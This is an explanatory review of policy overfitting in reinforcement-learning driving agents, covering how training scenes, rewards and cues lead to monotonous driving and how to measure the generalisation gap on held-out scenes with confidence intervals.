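# Policy overfitting in reinforcement-learning driving agents and its diagnosis from trajectory variety

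## Driving agents, training scenes and overfitting

A driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one in research. One way to produce such a program is reinforcement learning, in which the agent drives, the simulator scores the driving, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make higher scores more likely. The method needs no recordings of human drivers, and a simulated car can crash thousands of times without harm. But an agent can drive almost perfectly on its training roads and fail on new ones because it relied on peculiarities of the training roads. This well-known weakness is called policy overfitting. A possible sign of it is monotonous driving, in which the agent repeats the same few paths and speeds whatever the road requires.

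### Learning from reward

At each time step, often a tenth of a second, the agent receives an observation and returns an action. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, today nearly always a neural network. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, describes an early example. The agent's observations could include camera images and measurements such as speed, and a route planner added an instruction to go left, right or straight on at the next junction. Each action was three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. After every step the simulator returned a reward, a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and progress towards the goal raised the reward, while collision damage, driving on the pavement and driving in the opposite lane lowered it. An episode, or one attempt at a drive, ended when the car reached its goal,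 hit something or ran out of time.

Training changes the network's weights so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for a little less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1.

The designer chooses the reward. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) rewards distance covered along the lane, adds a small bonus for speed, and ends the episode with +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparser reward: the percentage of the route completed in each step, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode. Neither reward has a term for variety, so if one speed and one kind of turn earn the full return on every training scene, the reward gives the agent no incentive to learn others.

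### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning uses no reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a network on about 14 hours of human driving. The drivers indicated what they intended to do next as they drove, such as turning left at the next junction, and the network learned to predict the driver's action from the recorded observation and that intention. This training doesn't take into account where the network's own actions would have taken the car. When the network drives, a small steering error can therefore put the car in a position that the recordings hardly cover, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning works in closed loop, meaning that the agent's actions determine what it encounters next, so it gets practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

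Some of the literature on uniform driving is about agents trained by imitation. *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies reliance on a single expert demonstration as the cause of "conservative and homogeneous driving behaviors" that generalise poorly. That explanation can't apply to an agent trained purely on reward, which has no demonstration to copy, even if it drives the same way. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a policy learns by reinforcement with privileged access to the simulator's internal state, and a camera-only planner then learns from this policy's rollouts (complete drives) instead of human ones. A narrow habit in such a planner could have come from either stage.

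### Where the scenes come from

A scene is one concrete driving situation, consisting of a road layout, a route, a starting state and the behaviour of the other traffic. Simulators differ a good deal in how they supply scenes.

CARLA's scenes are towns that people built by hand. The original release had two, Town 1 with 2.9 km of drivable road for training and Town 2 with 1.4 km for testing. The towns now listed in CARLA's *Maps and navigation* include one with a roundabout, one with long motorways, a rural one with narrow roads, and two secret towns used only for a public competition. CARLA's *Town 13* describes a 10 by 10 km map that is paired with Town 12, so that agents can train on one and be tested on the other, and calls the pair "ideal for exposing overfitting issues". Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*,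 reviewed around 100 CARLA papers and found that most still concentrate on a few maps, above all the simple Town01 and Town02.

MetaDrive generates its roads from randomly chosen blocks, such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and T-junctions. An algorithm randomizes each block's lane count and curvature, then attaches it to the existing network. If the new block crosses an old one, the algorithm discards it and tries again. This process can in principle produce an endless supply of maps. Li and colleagues accepted plainer graphics to make the simulator faster.

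A third family of simulators replays recorded traffic. It includes Waymax, nuPlan, Nocturne and the simulator introduced in *GPUDrive* (2024). *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) builds its training framework on Waymax. A V-Max scene lasts nine seconds at ten steps per second. The first second normally replays the recording to give the policy some history, and then the policy takes over one car. In the simplest form of replay, the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks whatever the agent does. MetaDrive can also import recordings, and it can use a reactive, rule-based driver to control the surrounding cars.

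*TerraZero* (2026) calls hand-crafted scenarios "inevitably incomplete" and logged data "realistic but mundane". Even a large set of recordings may therefore contain very few situations in which a driver has to do something unusual.

### Why a fixed stock is a training set

In supervised learning, the training set is a file of examples. A reinforcement-learning agent can overfit too, even though it produces its own examples by driving, without limit. The field's habits made this easy to overlook. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the traditional form of the problem assumes that the training and testing environments are identical.

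The agent can't produce new scenes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes this with the notion of a context, such as a random seed, a map number or a list of parameters, which determines the situation for a whole episode and changes only between episodes. The set of contexts available during training plays the role of the training dataset in supervised learning. In the survey's standard example, a suite of video games, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels. It spends an average of 125,000 steps on each level, which gives it ample opportunity to memorize the levels instead of learning how to play the game.

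The CARLA agent of 2017 trained for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving, in a town with 2.9 km of road. At an average of only 10 km/h, it would have covered about 2,800 km, more than 900 times the length of the road network. Additional steps would give the agent more experience of the same roads. By contrast, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of training scenarios from 10 to 50,000 and found that agents trained on more scenarios generalised better to held-out maps.

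The features that a policy overfits to are often simple. If a hazard always appears at the same bend, or always after the same distance, the policy can learn to brake at that location and ignore the hazard itself. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) addresses the same problem in imitation learning. It describes a route generator that guards against such shortcuts by sampling trigger points from all CARLA maps and varying details such as the spacing of cars in a traffic stream.

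### The generalisation gap

Write J(π, s) for the expected performance of policy π in scene s, averaged over repeated rollouts. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = [average of J(π, s) over the training scenes] − [average of J(π, s) over the held-out scenes],

where held-out scenes are ones that the developer kept out of training and uses only for testing. This is the survey's definition in the vocabulary of driving. J could be the return, but Li and colleagues prefer the success rate, the share of episodes in which the car arrives, because returns vary drastically with road length and traffic density. A gap in returns may reflect nothing more than shorter test routes.

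A large gap is a sign of overfitting, but a small one doesn't rule it out. According to the survey, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere. Such a policy is underfitting, since it has not learned to drive even in its training scenes. The 2017 CARLA agent was close to this state on longer routes, where it reached its goal in only 14% of attempts on empty streets in the town where it had trained. It did even worse in the new town, but an engineer should first improve its driving in the training town. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the training score.

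A difference in difficulty between the training and held-out scenes can also produce a gap. If the held-out scenes have heavier traffic or tighter junctions, any driver will do worse on them, including one that never saw either set. But in one of Li and colleagues' experiments with recorded scenes, agents did slightly better on the test set than on the training set. The researchers thought this was probably because people had hand-picked the test scenes, while the training scenes came from raw data with some invalid cases.

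To check roughly whether the held-out scenes are harder than the training scenes, one can run a reference driver on both, such as a rule-based planner that nobody tuned on either set. Suppose the agent succeeds on 96% of training scenes and 61% of held-out ones, while the reference driver succeeds on 94% and 82%. Difficulty then plausibly accounts for about 12 points of the agent's 35-point drop, leaving 23 to explain. The estimate is crude because scenes that are hard for a rule-based planner may not be hard for a network.

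The gap does not reveal shortcuts that work equally well in the training and held-out scenes. Charraut and colleagues point out that if an agent's route ends where the recorded human's drive ended, a route that stops just before a traffic light reveals that the light was red. A policy could learn to stop at the end of the route without learning to respond to the light. Held-out recordings contain the same clue, so the policy would pass the test but fail on a real street.

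Overfitting also depends on where the agent will drive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trains on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of drivable lanes, because the car is intended for use there. Memorizing the city's junctions is not a serious fault in that car, and held-out scenes with new traffic on familiar streets would be a more useful test than scenes on new streets.

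### Two kinds of variety

A hypothetical agent trains on a single rectangular block in a country that drives on the right. Every episode is a lap or part of a lap, every turn is a right turn, and the road is empty. The agent learns to drive at a constant 25 km/h, even through the corners, and completes every episode. Its speed profile, the plot of speed against time or distance, is a flat line.

If the agent is behind a lorry moving at 10 km/h towards a crossroads, with an instruction to turn left, it carries on at 25 km/h and closes a 20-metre gap in about five seconds. A competent driver would slow down, keep a distance, wait for a break in the oncoming traffic and turn. Without the lorry, the agent might well have turned right.

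Within-scene variety is how much the agent's trajectories (its recorded positions, headings and speeds) differ when it drives the same scene repeatedly, such as the lorry scene twenty times. Between-scene variety is how much its typical trajectory in one scene differs from its typical trajectory in another, such as the lorry scene and an empty right turn. Monotonous driving means low between-scene variety across scenes that call for different maneuvers or speeds. The scenes on the training block all require the same driving, so the agent's flat speed profile is not a fault there.

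A good driver that handles the lorry scene in the same sensible way twenty times shows almost no within-scene variety, so low variety is not a fault in itself either. Variety also depends on how the test software is set to choose actions. Many policies output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it during training, but Jaeger and colleagues note that developers typically switch to a single statistic, such as the mean, at test time. With identical traffic and a deterministic simulator, twenty rollouts would then be identical. An agent with noisy steering can score high on within-scene variety while making the same mistake in every scene.

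Published findings about "diversity" need to be sorted by the kind of variety they measure. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports severely limited diversity in two existing driving models, and reports that a further round of reinforcement learning increased diversity in its own proposed model. The paper compares eight sampled plans with one another, so it measures variety within a scene. Its results are evidence that reinforcement learning need not narrow a policy, but they can't show whether a policy drives a left turn differently from a right one.

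### The claim to test

The diagnostic claim is that monotonous driving is a warning sign of policy overfitting, but that a held-out test is needed to confirm it. A policy that takes the same path at the same speed in different situations is probably not using the parts of the observation that distinguish them, and it will succeed only as long as the scenes don't require it to respond to those differences.

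Inferring overfitting from monotonous driving can fail in either direction. An agent may drive monotonously because its reward favours slow driving or because it has barely learned anything. In either case, it will do about as badly on its training scenes as on new ones. An agent may also overfit without driving monotonously. If it had memorised each junction of Town 1 separately, braking at some and swinging wide at others, it would show plenty of between-scene variety there and could still drive badly in Town 2.

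## How training leads an agent to repeat a few maneuvers

Five features of a training setup can let a narrow policy earn as much reward on the training scenes as a versatile one, or more. Each affects the recorded paths and speeds differently, and some leave the driving quite varied. Researchers did much of the basic experimental work between 2017 and 2019, on video games, mazes and simulated robots. Driving studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm parts of it, although several of the clearest cases come from a planner trained by imitation.

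### Memorised action sequences

In a deterministic scene, the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can earn the full return with a fixed list of actions, without using its observations of the traffic.

Suppose an agent has to turn left across an oncoming lane at a junction without lights. It starts 54 metres from the crossing point, where its path meets that lane. Two oncoming cars travel at 10 m/s and start 50 and 70 metres from the crossing point, so they pass it after 5 and 7 seconds. The simulator repeats this exactly in every episode. At ten actions per second, the agent learns to hold 10 m/s for 20 actions (20 metres), brake evenly to 4 m/s over the next 20 actions (14 metres), and roll at 4 m/s for another 50 (20 metres). It reaches the crossing point after 9 seconds, two seconds behind the second car, and completes the turn.

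If the oncoming cars start two seconds later, they pass the crossing point after 7 and 9 seconds. The agent drives exactly as before and collides with the second car. A driver who watched the traffic would have stopped before the crossing point and crossed at around 11 seconds. If there were no oncoming cars, the agent would still brake and creep across the junction.

In training, an agent that has memorised a fixed sequence of maneuvers earns practically the same return as one that responds to traffic. The two can be told apart only when the traffic changes, because the memorising agent repeats the same speed profile to the tenth of a second while the other agent's profile changes with the traffic.

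Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed that an agent can score well in some games by memorizing sequences of actions. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games. In its original version, each game always started in the same state and contained no randomness. They ran an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried as a tree, follows the best branch found so far and occasionally tries a random action. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a method that trains a neural network. On Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 against DQN's 673, but DQN scored higher on the other three games in the comparison.

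The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN's hardly changed (3,123 and 687). Random starting positions are a weaker remedy. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with them, because everything after the start remains deterministic.

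It would be natural to conclude that neural networks don't memorise in this way, but Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that they do. Their agents collected objects in small mazes, where the best possible score was 2.1. Agents with a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, reached 2.1 on their training mazes whether they had 10 of them or 10,000. On new mazes the scores were very different:

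| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In another experiment, the researchers randomly chose which objects were good and which were bad in each training maze, so agents could score well only by memorizing individual mazes. Agents trained on 10 or 100 mazes still scored 2.1. Sticky actions and random starts did not prevent this overfitting. They did not reveal it either, because the overfitted agents still scored well when the researchers added this randomness to the training mazes at test time.

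In a left turn, a network can tie its actions to places instead of moments, so that the car rolls at 4 m/s when it is 34 metres into the approach. If a control sticks for a tenth of a second, the car ends up slightly out of position, and the network responds with the action that belongs to the new position. The agent corrects the disturbance but still ignores the oncoming cars. Disturbing the controls therefore exposes only a memorised sequence of timed actions, while changing the traffic exposes both kinds of memorising.

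A timing failure much like the delayed-traffic example occurred in CARLA. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner to imitate a rule-based expert, then altered its inputs to see what it relied on. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent at a time CARLA sets from the agent's speed. The arrangement of parked cars was unique to this scenario, so the planner learned to brake before the parked car had moved. Braking early delayed the cut-in, and the planner, which had never encountered a late one, accelerated into the car. When the researchers moved the agent to within 6 metres of the parked car, the planned speed jumped to 36 km/h. Fixed scenario timing can therefore mislead a driving network, but this planner learned from recordings, so the case does not show how often reinforcement learning leads to the same fault.

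Even an agent that has memorised each junction separately repeats itself when it drives one road several times with different traffic.

### A narrow band of visited states

As a reinforcement-learning agent improves, it repeats the actions that have brought high rewards and collects less and less experience of anything else. This narrowing can reinforce itself, because once the agent's sampled plans are nearly alike, their rewards are too, and the algorithm has few differences to learn from. The details of the algorithm can also reduce variety. Delavari and colleagues cite a method for reusing stored experience in which a badly chosen sampling setting caused premature convergence or a loss of behavioural diversity.

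Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, studied the effect in simulated robots that walk, hop or swim. The standard versions of these tasks start the robot in almost the same posture every time, and most of them end the episode when it falls. The resulting policies were "highly trajectory centric", the paper's term for policies that work only in the narrow region the robot tended to visit during training. The walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but it fell after a small push and couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't correct its heading once something had changed it. These policies were linear functions of the observation, or only slightly richer, so this kind of overfitting doesn't require a large neural network.

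The researchers then widened the range of starting states. Some walkers began lying on the ground, and swimmers began at random headings. The researchers also changed other things, including the reward, which now gave credit for standing up or facing the right way. To test the new policies, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, which they had never done in training. Agents trained from varied starts did best, even compared with agents trained from narrow starts without early termination, so the benefit didn't come merely from letting episodes continue after a fall.

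The same problem can easily arise by accident in driving. Suppose every episode starts with the car centred in its lane and pointing along it, and ends when the car first hits something or leaves the road. The agent soon learns to stay near the centre, and then gets almost no practice at recovering from positions such as a metre to the left with the car at an angle. Its recorded paths through a given bend are nearly identical. If the tester starts the car a metre to one side, it may weave, drift further out or leave the road.

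Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner, which had also memorised its expert's lane changes, often kept accelerating after a collision, sometimes into further collisions. Its training data contained only successful drives. A reward-trained agent also gets no practice at responding to a collision if its episodes end at the first one, as they do in the setup of Jaeger and colleagues.

Of the five mechanisms, this one most directly produces repeated paths. But competent lane keeping also produces closely clustered paths, so the clustering indicates a fault only if the car can't return to those paths after leaving them.

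### Incidental cues

An agent can also respond to the wrong part of what it observes. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an observation as a combination of two parts:

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

Here s is the true state of the scene, such as the positions of the cars, and θ identifies the particular scene. The function f extracts features that mean the same thing in every scene, such as the distance to the car ahead. The function g_θ produces features specific to scene θ, such as how the buildings look, and h combines both sets of features into what the agent receives. Observational overfitting occurs when the agent relies on the features from g_θ.

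Suppose that in the training town every left turn on the agent's routes comes just after a yellow warehouse. Let x be the distance to the turn as judged from the road markings, and y the same distance as judged from the warehouse. In the training town x and y are always equal, so a policy that steers according to

αx + (1 − α)y

drives identically whatever the value of α. No amount of training in that town can show that α should be 1. In a town where the warehouse stands elsewhere, or doesn't exist, every other value gives the wrong steering.

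Song and colleagues analysed a linear control problem with this structure. With a single training level, a family of such mixtures was optimal. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can't remove the incidental part. In their experiments, the generalisation gap grew as they added incidental dimensions to the observation. Networks with more or wider layers had a smaller gap, even though the extra layers did not let these linear policies represent anything new.

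The researchers also found the effect in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where they rewarded the agent for moving right. They trained it on 47 levels and tested it on 11 others. A map of the pixels that influenced its actions highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the test score from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The gain of roughly 10% is real but modest, and the agent could still rely on the clouds and textures.

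Camera images offer far more such cues than a list of positions does. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2018) found that overfitting in continuous-control tasks was more prominent when agents observed natural images. But the planner of Gerstenecker and colleagues still learned shortcuts, even though it received object positions and a simple road map instead of camera images. It had learned to respond to cones with the same swerve, wherever they stood. It swerved correctly around roadworks in its own lane, but it swerved in the same way when the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road. When they removed only the cones and left the warning sign in the planner's lane, it failed to swerve.

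The same planner used its own heading as a cue. The expert it copied pulled out around an obstacle only when the road was clear, so in the recordings the road was always clear when the car was at an angle. The researchers rotated the planner's car while oncoming traffic blocked the way. In all four scenarios they tried, the planned speed rose abruptly to normal driving speed at around 10 to 15 degrees. An agent trained on reward might have lost this habit through collisions, but only if its training scenes sometimes put it at that angle with a car approaching.

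An agent that relies on incidental cues can still drive in widely varied ways. One that relies on the warehouse as a cue turns left at some junctions and goes straight at others, and the roadworks planner changes its path often. Because these changes depend on the wrong cues, an agent may begin a turn too early in a new town or swerve around an obstacle that isn't in the lane. An engineer who looked only at how much the trajectories differed would not detect this fault.

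### Rewards that favour one speed or too much caution

Sometimes an agent drives uniformly because uniform driving earns the most reward. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated highway driving, uses a speed reward that peaks at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The agent earns 1.0 per step at that speed, 0.68 at 14 m/s, 0.13 at 10 m/s and about 0.02 at 17 m/s. The study also counts stopping on the highway as an accident. These rules suit the highway they were designed for, but the speed term depends only on the agent's speed. If an engineer reused it on streets with bends and changing limits, it would still reward driving at 15 m/s the most, and a plot of all recorded speeds would show a single sharp peak.

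Rewards can also push an agent towards doing very little. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own method with agents trained on other published rewards, some of which contain penalties and no credit for progress. Under these rewards, an agent scores zero by standing still and can score no higher by driving. Agents trained on such a reward with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, settled at speeds close to zero. Another reward gave credit for driving but had large safety penalties, and agents trained on it drove comfortably but often too conservatively.

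Reward shaping, which adds reward terms to encourage desirable habits, can also narrow an agent's behaviour in a less obvious way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a bonus for staying near the lane centre, combined with safety rewards, can leave an agent persistently following other vehicles at low speed. As an invented example, suppose the agent earns 1 point per second in the lane centre, overtaking takes it out of the centre for 4 seconds, and each attempt carries a 2% risk of a 100-point collision penalty. Overtaking then loses 6 points on average. If the higher speed afterwards gains only 3 points over the rest of the episode, the agent scores higher by staying behind the vehicle ahead.

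Jaeger and colleagues report that a policy trained in CARLA with a popular shaped reward, which gives credit for a speed of zero at a red light, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Later in training, it still slowed down near them. When the researchers used larger batches of experience for each update, policies trained with PPO got stuck on many routes and didn't drive at all.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the reward sets the driving style. The researchers trained one network under many different rewards, with the current reward weights as an extra input. Changing only those weights made the same network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The cautious version reached its goal least often and collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers attribute the extra collisions to hesitation,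 which can create unsafe situations in dense traffic.

This mechanism produces monotonous speeds more reliably than any of the others, but it needn't involve overfitting.

### A narrow menu of training tasks

An agent has no incentive to learn to merge if its training never requires it. Delavari and colleagues found that most of the CARLA studies they reviewed confine training and testing to elementary tasks such as lane keeping, obeying traffic lights and crossing intersections. Negotiated lane changes, roundabouts and cooperative merges are rare. Many papers test on only one or two scenario templates, such as a T-junction or a five-lane highway, with no pedestrians or irregular road shapes. The other cars often run on CARLA's built-in autopilot, which obeys the rules, so the agent never encounters a reckless driver.

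In some of these studies, the controls limit how much the driving can vary. One study fixes the throttle, so the agent can't speed up in some situations and not others. Another fixes the steering and gives the agent only throttle and brake, behind a single lead vehicle. The review also notes that maneuvers learned for a given junction or speed profile rarely carry over to unfamiliar roads and traffic. It surveys the tasks researchers set and how they judged the results, but doesn't measure trajectories, so it is good evidence of narrow training and only indirect evidence of monotonous driving.

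A large and realistic collection of scenes can still require only a few maneuvers. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a rule-based planner called PDM, which by design can't change lanes. It scored 92 out of 100 on Val14, a widely used set of scenes built from recorded traffic, but 42 on interPlan, which adds hand-made difficult situations to the same kind of recording. An agent trained on scenes like those in Val14 would gain little from learning to change lanes.

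This mechanism shows up as a maneuver missing from the recordings. When a new scene requires that maneuver, the agent uses one it has already learned, such as waiting behind a parked van instead of going around it. An average score can hide the omission if few test scenes require the maneuver. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) uses a design that would expose it. The study trains separate agents, each on 1,000 scenarios of a single type, and another agent on all three types together, then tests every agent on every type. A separate condition includes "easy" scenarios, which an agent can solve by maintaining its current course. A training set full of such scenarios would reward an agent for repeating that one behavior.

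The variety of training situations also depends on how other drivers behave. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies with PPO by self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars. Training ran for 100 billion agent steps, equivalent to more than 300 years of driving. A policy trained on a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. The researchers then replaced the other cars with ones driven by IDM, a standard rule-based model that keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The policy's at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher, and it didn't fall steadily with further training. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, made the difference larger.

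The researchers conclude that the policies overfitted to their training opponents. Their collision rates support this better than their benchmark scores do. On 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, the self-play policy scored 59.5 among other self-play cars and 46.7 among IDM cars, a drop of 22%. But PDM, which had not trained with either kind of traffic, dropped 17%, and a planner that itself drove by the IDM rules dropped 27%, so the self-play traffic may simply have been easier to drive in. The collision rates show that training kept collisions near zero in familiar traffic but brought no steady improvement in the other kind.

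Training on too few road tasks can therefore look different in the recordings from training with too few types of traffic. An agent that has only followed lanes will drive monotonously even in scenes that call for other maneuvers. The self-play policy drove assertively and handled interactive scenes better than PDM, but its weakness appeared mainly as collisions with drivers who behaved in unfamiliar ways.

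## Holding out scenes and measuring the generalisation gap

An engineer who suspects overfitting because an agent's trajectories vary little has to test the agent on held-out scenes. The gap between its performance on training scenes and on held-out scenes depends on which scenes the engineer holds out, how many and how hard they are, and how good driving is defined.

### What to hold out

A tester can change as little as the car's starting position or as much as the whole town:

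| New in the test | Unchanged | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Start positions | Roads, routes and traffic | The policy works only near the paths it drove in training |
| Traffic | Roads and routes | It memorised the timing or habits of the training traffic |
| Routes | The town | It learned particular turns at particular junctions |
| Road layouts | The simulator's building blocks and general appearance | It fitted its steering and speed to particular bends and junctions |
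| Whole towns | The car, its sensors and the task | Any of the above, or reliance on local scenery |

Testing the agent in a new town is the most demanding test, but the result is the hardest to interpret because everything changes at once. Testing it in new traffic on familiar roads is narrower and gives a clearer result.

Held-out scenes can unintentionally overlap with training scenes. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten new routes in CARLA's Town 2, where the agents had also trained. Each training route ran between two points picked at random from 101 in this compact town, so the agents had probably already driven most of the streets on the test routes. The test therefore measures how well they handle new routes on roads from the same town, rather than how well they handle new roads. Similarly, if a junction appears in several recordings, a random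 split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting the recordings by location avoids this.

Generated scenes are easier to separate into training and test sets. PGDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps, always produces the same scene from a given random seed, so a developer can reserve some seeds for testing.

Developers also need a third set of scenes for choosing between versions of an agent. If they save many versions during training and keep whichever does best on the held-out scenes, that version's score on those scenes will be too high. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, avoided this by running 20 validation episodes in the training towns after every 10,000 training steps. They kept the version with the highest success rate and only then tested it in new towns. If an agent has already trained in every available town,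 the developer has to retrain it without one of them, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did when they removed Town13 from their planner's training data.

### Matching the difficulty

Unfamiliar scenes aren't necessarily harder. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with 20 cars, plus pedestrians and cyclists, then varied the number of cars. Their own agent succeeded on 57% of test routes with 20 cars, 33% with 40 and 70% with none. ChatScene-PPO, a comparison agent they trained on a reward for smooth driving, succeeded on 40%, 20% and 90% respectively. Car-free streets were as new to these agents as crowded ones, but holding out only car-free streets would have produced a negative generalisation gap.

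The first precaution is to draw the training and held-out scenes from the same source, with similar route lengths, junctions and traffic. Running a reference driver, such as the rule-based planner described earlier, on both sets then gives a rough check that they are equally difficult. A more reliable method is to train two agents, swapping the training and held-out sets for the second.

Suppose one agent trains on set A and succeeds on 95% of A and 60% of B. A second agent, trained in the same way on set B, succeeds on 85% of B and 80% of A. The gaps are 35 and 5 points. Each set is used once for training and once for testing, so any difference in difficulty cancels out of the average gap, which is 20 points. The first gap is larger because B is 15 points harder than A. This method requires twice as much training, but it doesn't assume that a rule-based planner and a neural network find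 the same scenes hard.

### Which measures to report

Success rate is the natural main measure, but it needs an explicit definition, because a looser one would give the same agent a higher score. Khanzada and Kwon count an episode as a success if the car comes within 2 metres of the goal. An episode fails if the car collides, stays off the road for a second, stays in the wrong lane for three seconds, drives below 1 km/h for ten seconds, overshoots the goal or runs out of time.

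A collision rate can be misleading on its own. Huang and colleagues tested one agent trained with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. On the test routes, this agent averaged 0.07 collisions per episode, compared with 0.20 for their own agent, but it averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. Another agent had no collisions but averaged 0.08 km/h. Agents that barely move can show almost no gap in collisions between training and held-out scenes, so evaluations should report collisions alongside success and average speed.

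Dividing collisions by distance helps, provided the tester first totals both across all episodes. If an agent crashes after 10 metres in one episode and drives 1 km safely in each of nine others, its overall rate is about 0.11 collisions per kilometre. The average of the ten separate rates is 10 per kilometre, because the short episode alone has a rate of 100. Khanzada and Kwon total the events and distances for this reason.

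Route completion, the share of the route the car covers before the episode ends, distinguishes an agent that fails at the last junction from one that fails at the first. It's also a useful check on measures of lane keeping, which cover only the road the agent drove. In one of the new towns, Khanzada and Kwon's standard agent crossed lane markings less often per 100 metres than any other agent they tested, but it reached the goal in only a third of its episodes.

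### Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 training scenes and 60 of 100 held-out scenes, with one episode in each. The gap is 30 percentage points. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 41 points. The gap is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 500 scenes in each set.

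Repeating scenes is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If the 100 episodes in each set were ten scenes driven ten times each, and the agent either always succeeded or always failed in a given scene, each set would contain only ten independent results. The same formula would then give an interval from about −6 to 66 points, which includes zero. The tester should average the repeats within each scene and count each scene as one result.

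This interval applies to one trained agent. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and explores with random actions, so two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different drivers. A claim about a training method, such as "training on ten maps leads to overfitting", requires several runs with different random seeds. If x̄ is the average gap over n runs and s is the standard deviation between them, the interval is

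x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where t is 2.78 for five runs. Suppose five runs produce gaps of 12, 22, 30, 38 and 48 points. The average is again 30, but the interval now runs from about 13 to 47. Khanzada and Kwon calculate their intervals for success rates in this way.

Intervals over seeds are safer for such claims because each run contributes only one number. The calculation doesn't assume that a run's episodes are independent, and adding episodes doesn't increase the sample size, which is the number of trained agents. But all the runs usually face the same test scenes, so the interval doesn't account for how results would vary with a different choice of scenes. An engineer diagnosing one agent has only one run to examine, so the number and variety of scenes matter more than the number of seeds.

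### Generated maps and recorded roads

The founding experiments in driving varied only the number of training maps. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGDrive, the predecessor of MetaDrive, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. They trained agents on seven sets of generated maps, ranging in size from 1 to 1,000 maps, and tested every agent on the same unseen maps. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer simulation steps), and repeated each experiment five times.

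Agents trained on a single map did much worse on unseen maps than on their own. As the number of training maps grew, success on those maps fell and success on unseen maps rose, until the two roughly matched. With more training maps, the agents also crashed and left the road less often on unseen maps. SAC generalised better than PPO. The paper reports these success rates only in plots, so the trend is clear but the exact size of the gap for each number of maps is not.

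The SAC agents trained for at most a million steps, however many maps they had. With 1,000 maps, that is an average of at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, per map. These agents practised far less on each map than the agent with only one, yet they drove better on new maps. The policies had overfitted to the shape of the road and the traffic on it, not to scenery. The agents had no camera and received simulated laser distances, the car's own state, and the positions of points along the route and of the four nearest vehicles.

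Smaller experiments in the same paper changed other features of the scenes. One group of agents always trained at a traffic density of 0.1 vehicles per lane per 10 metres, while another trained at densities between 0 and 0.4. The second group did better at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group had trained at.

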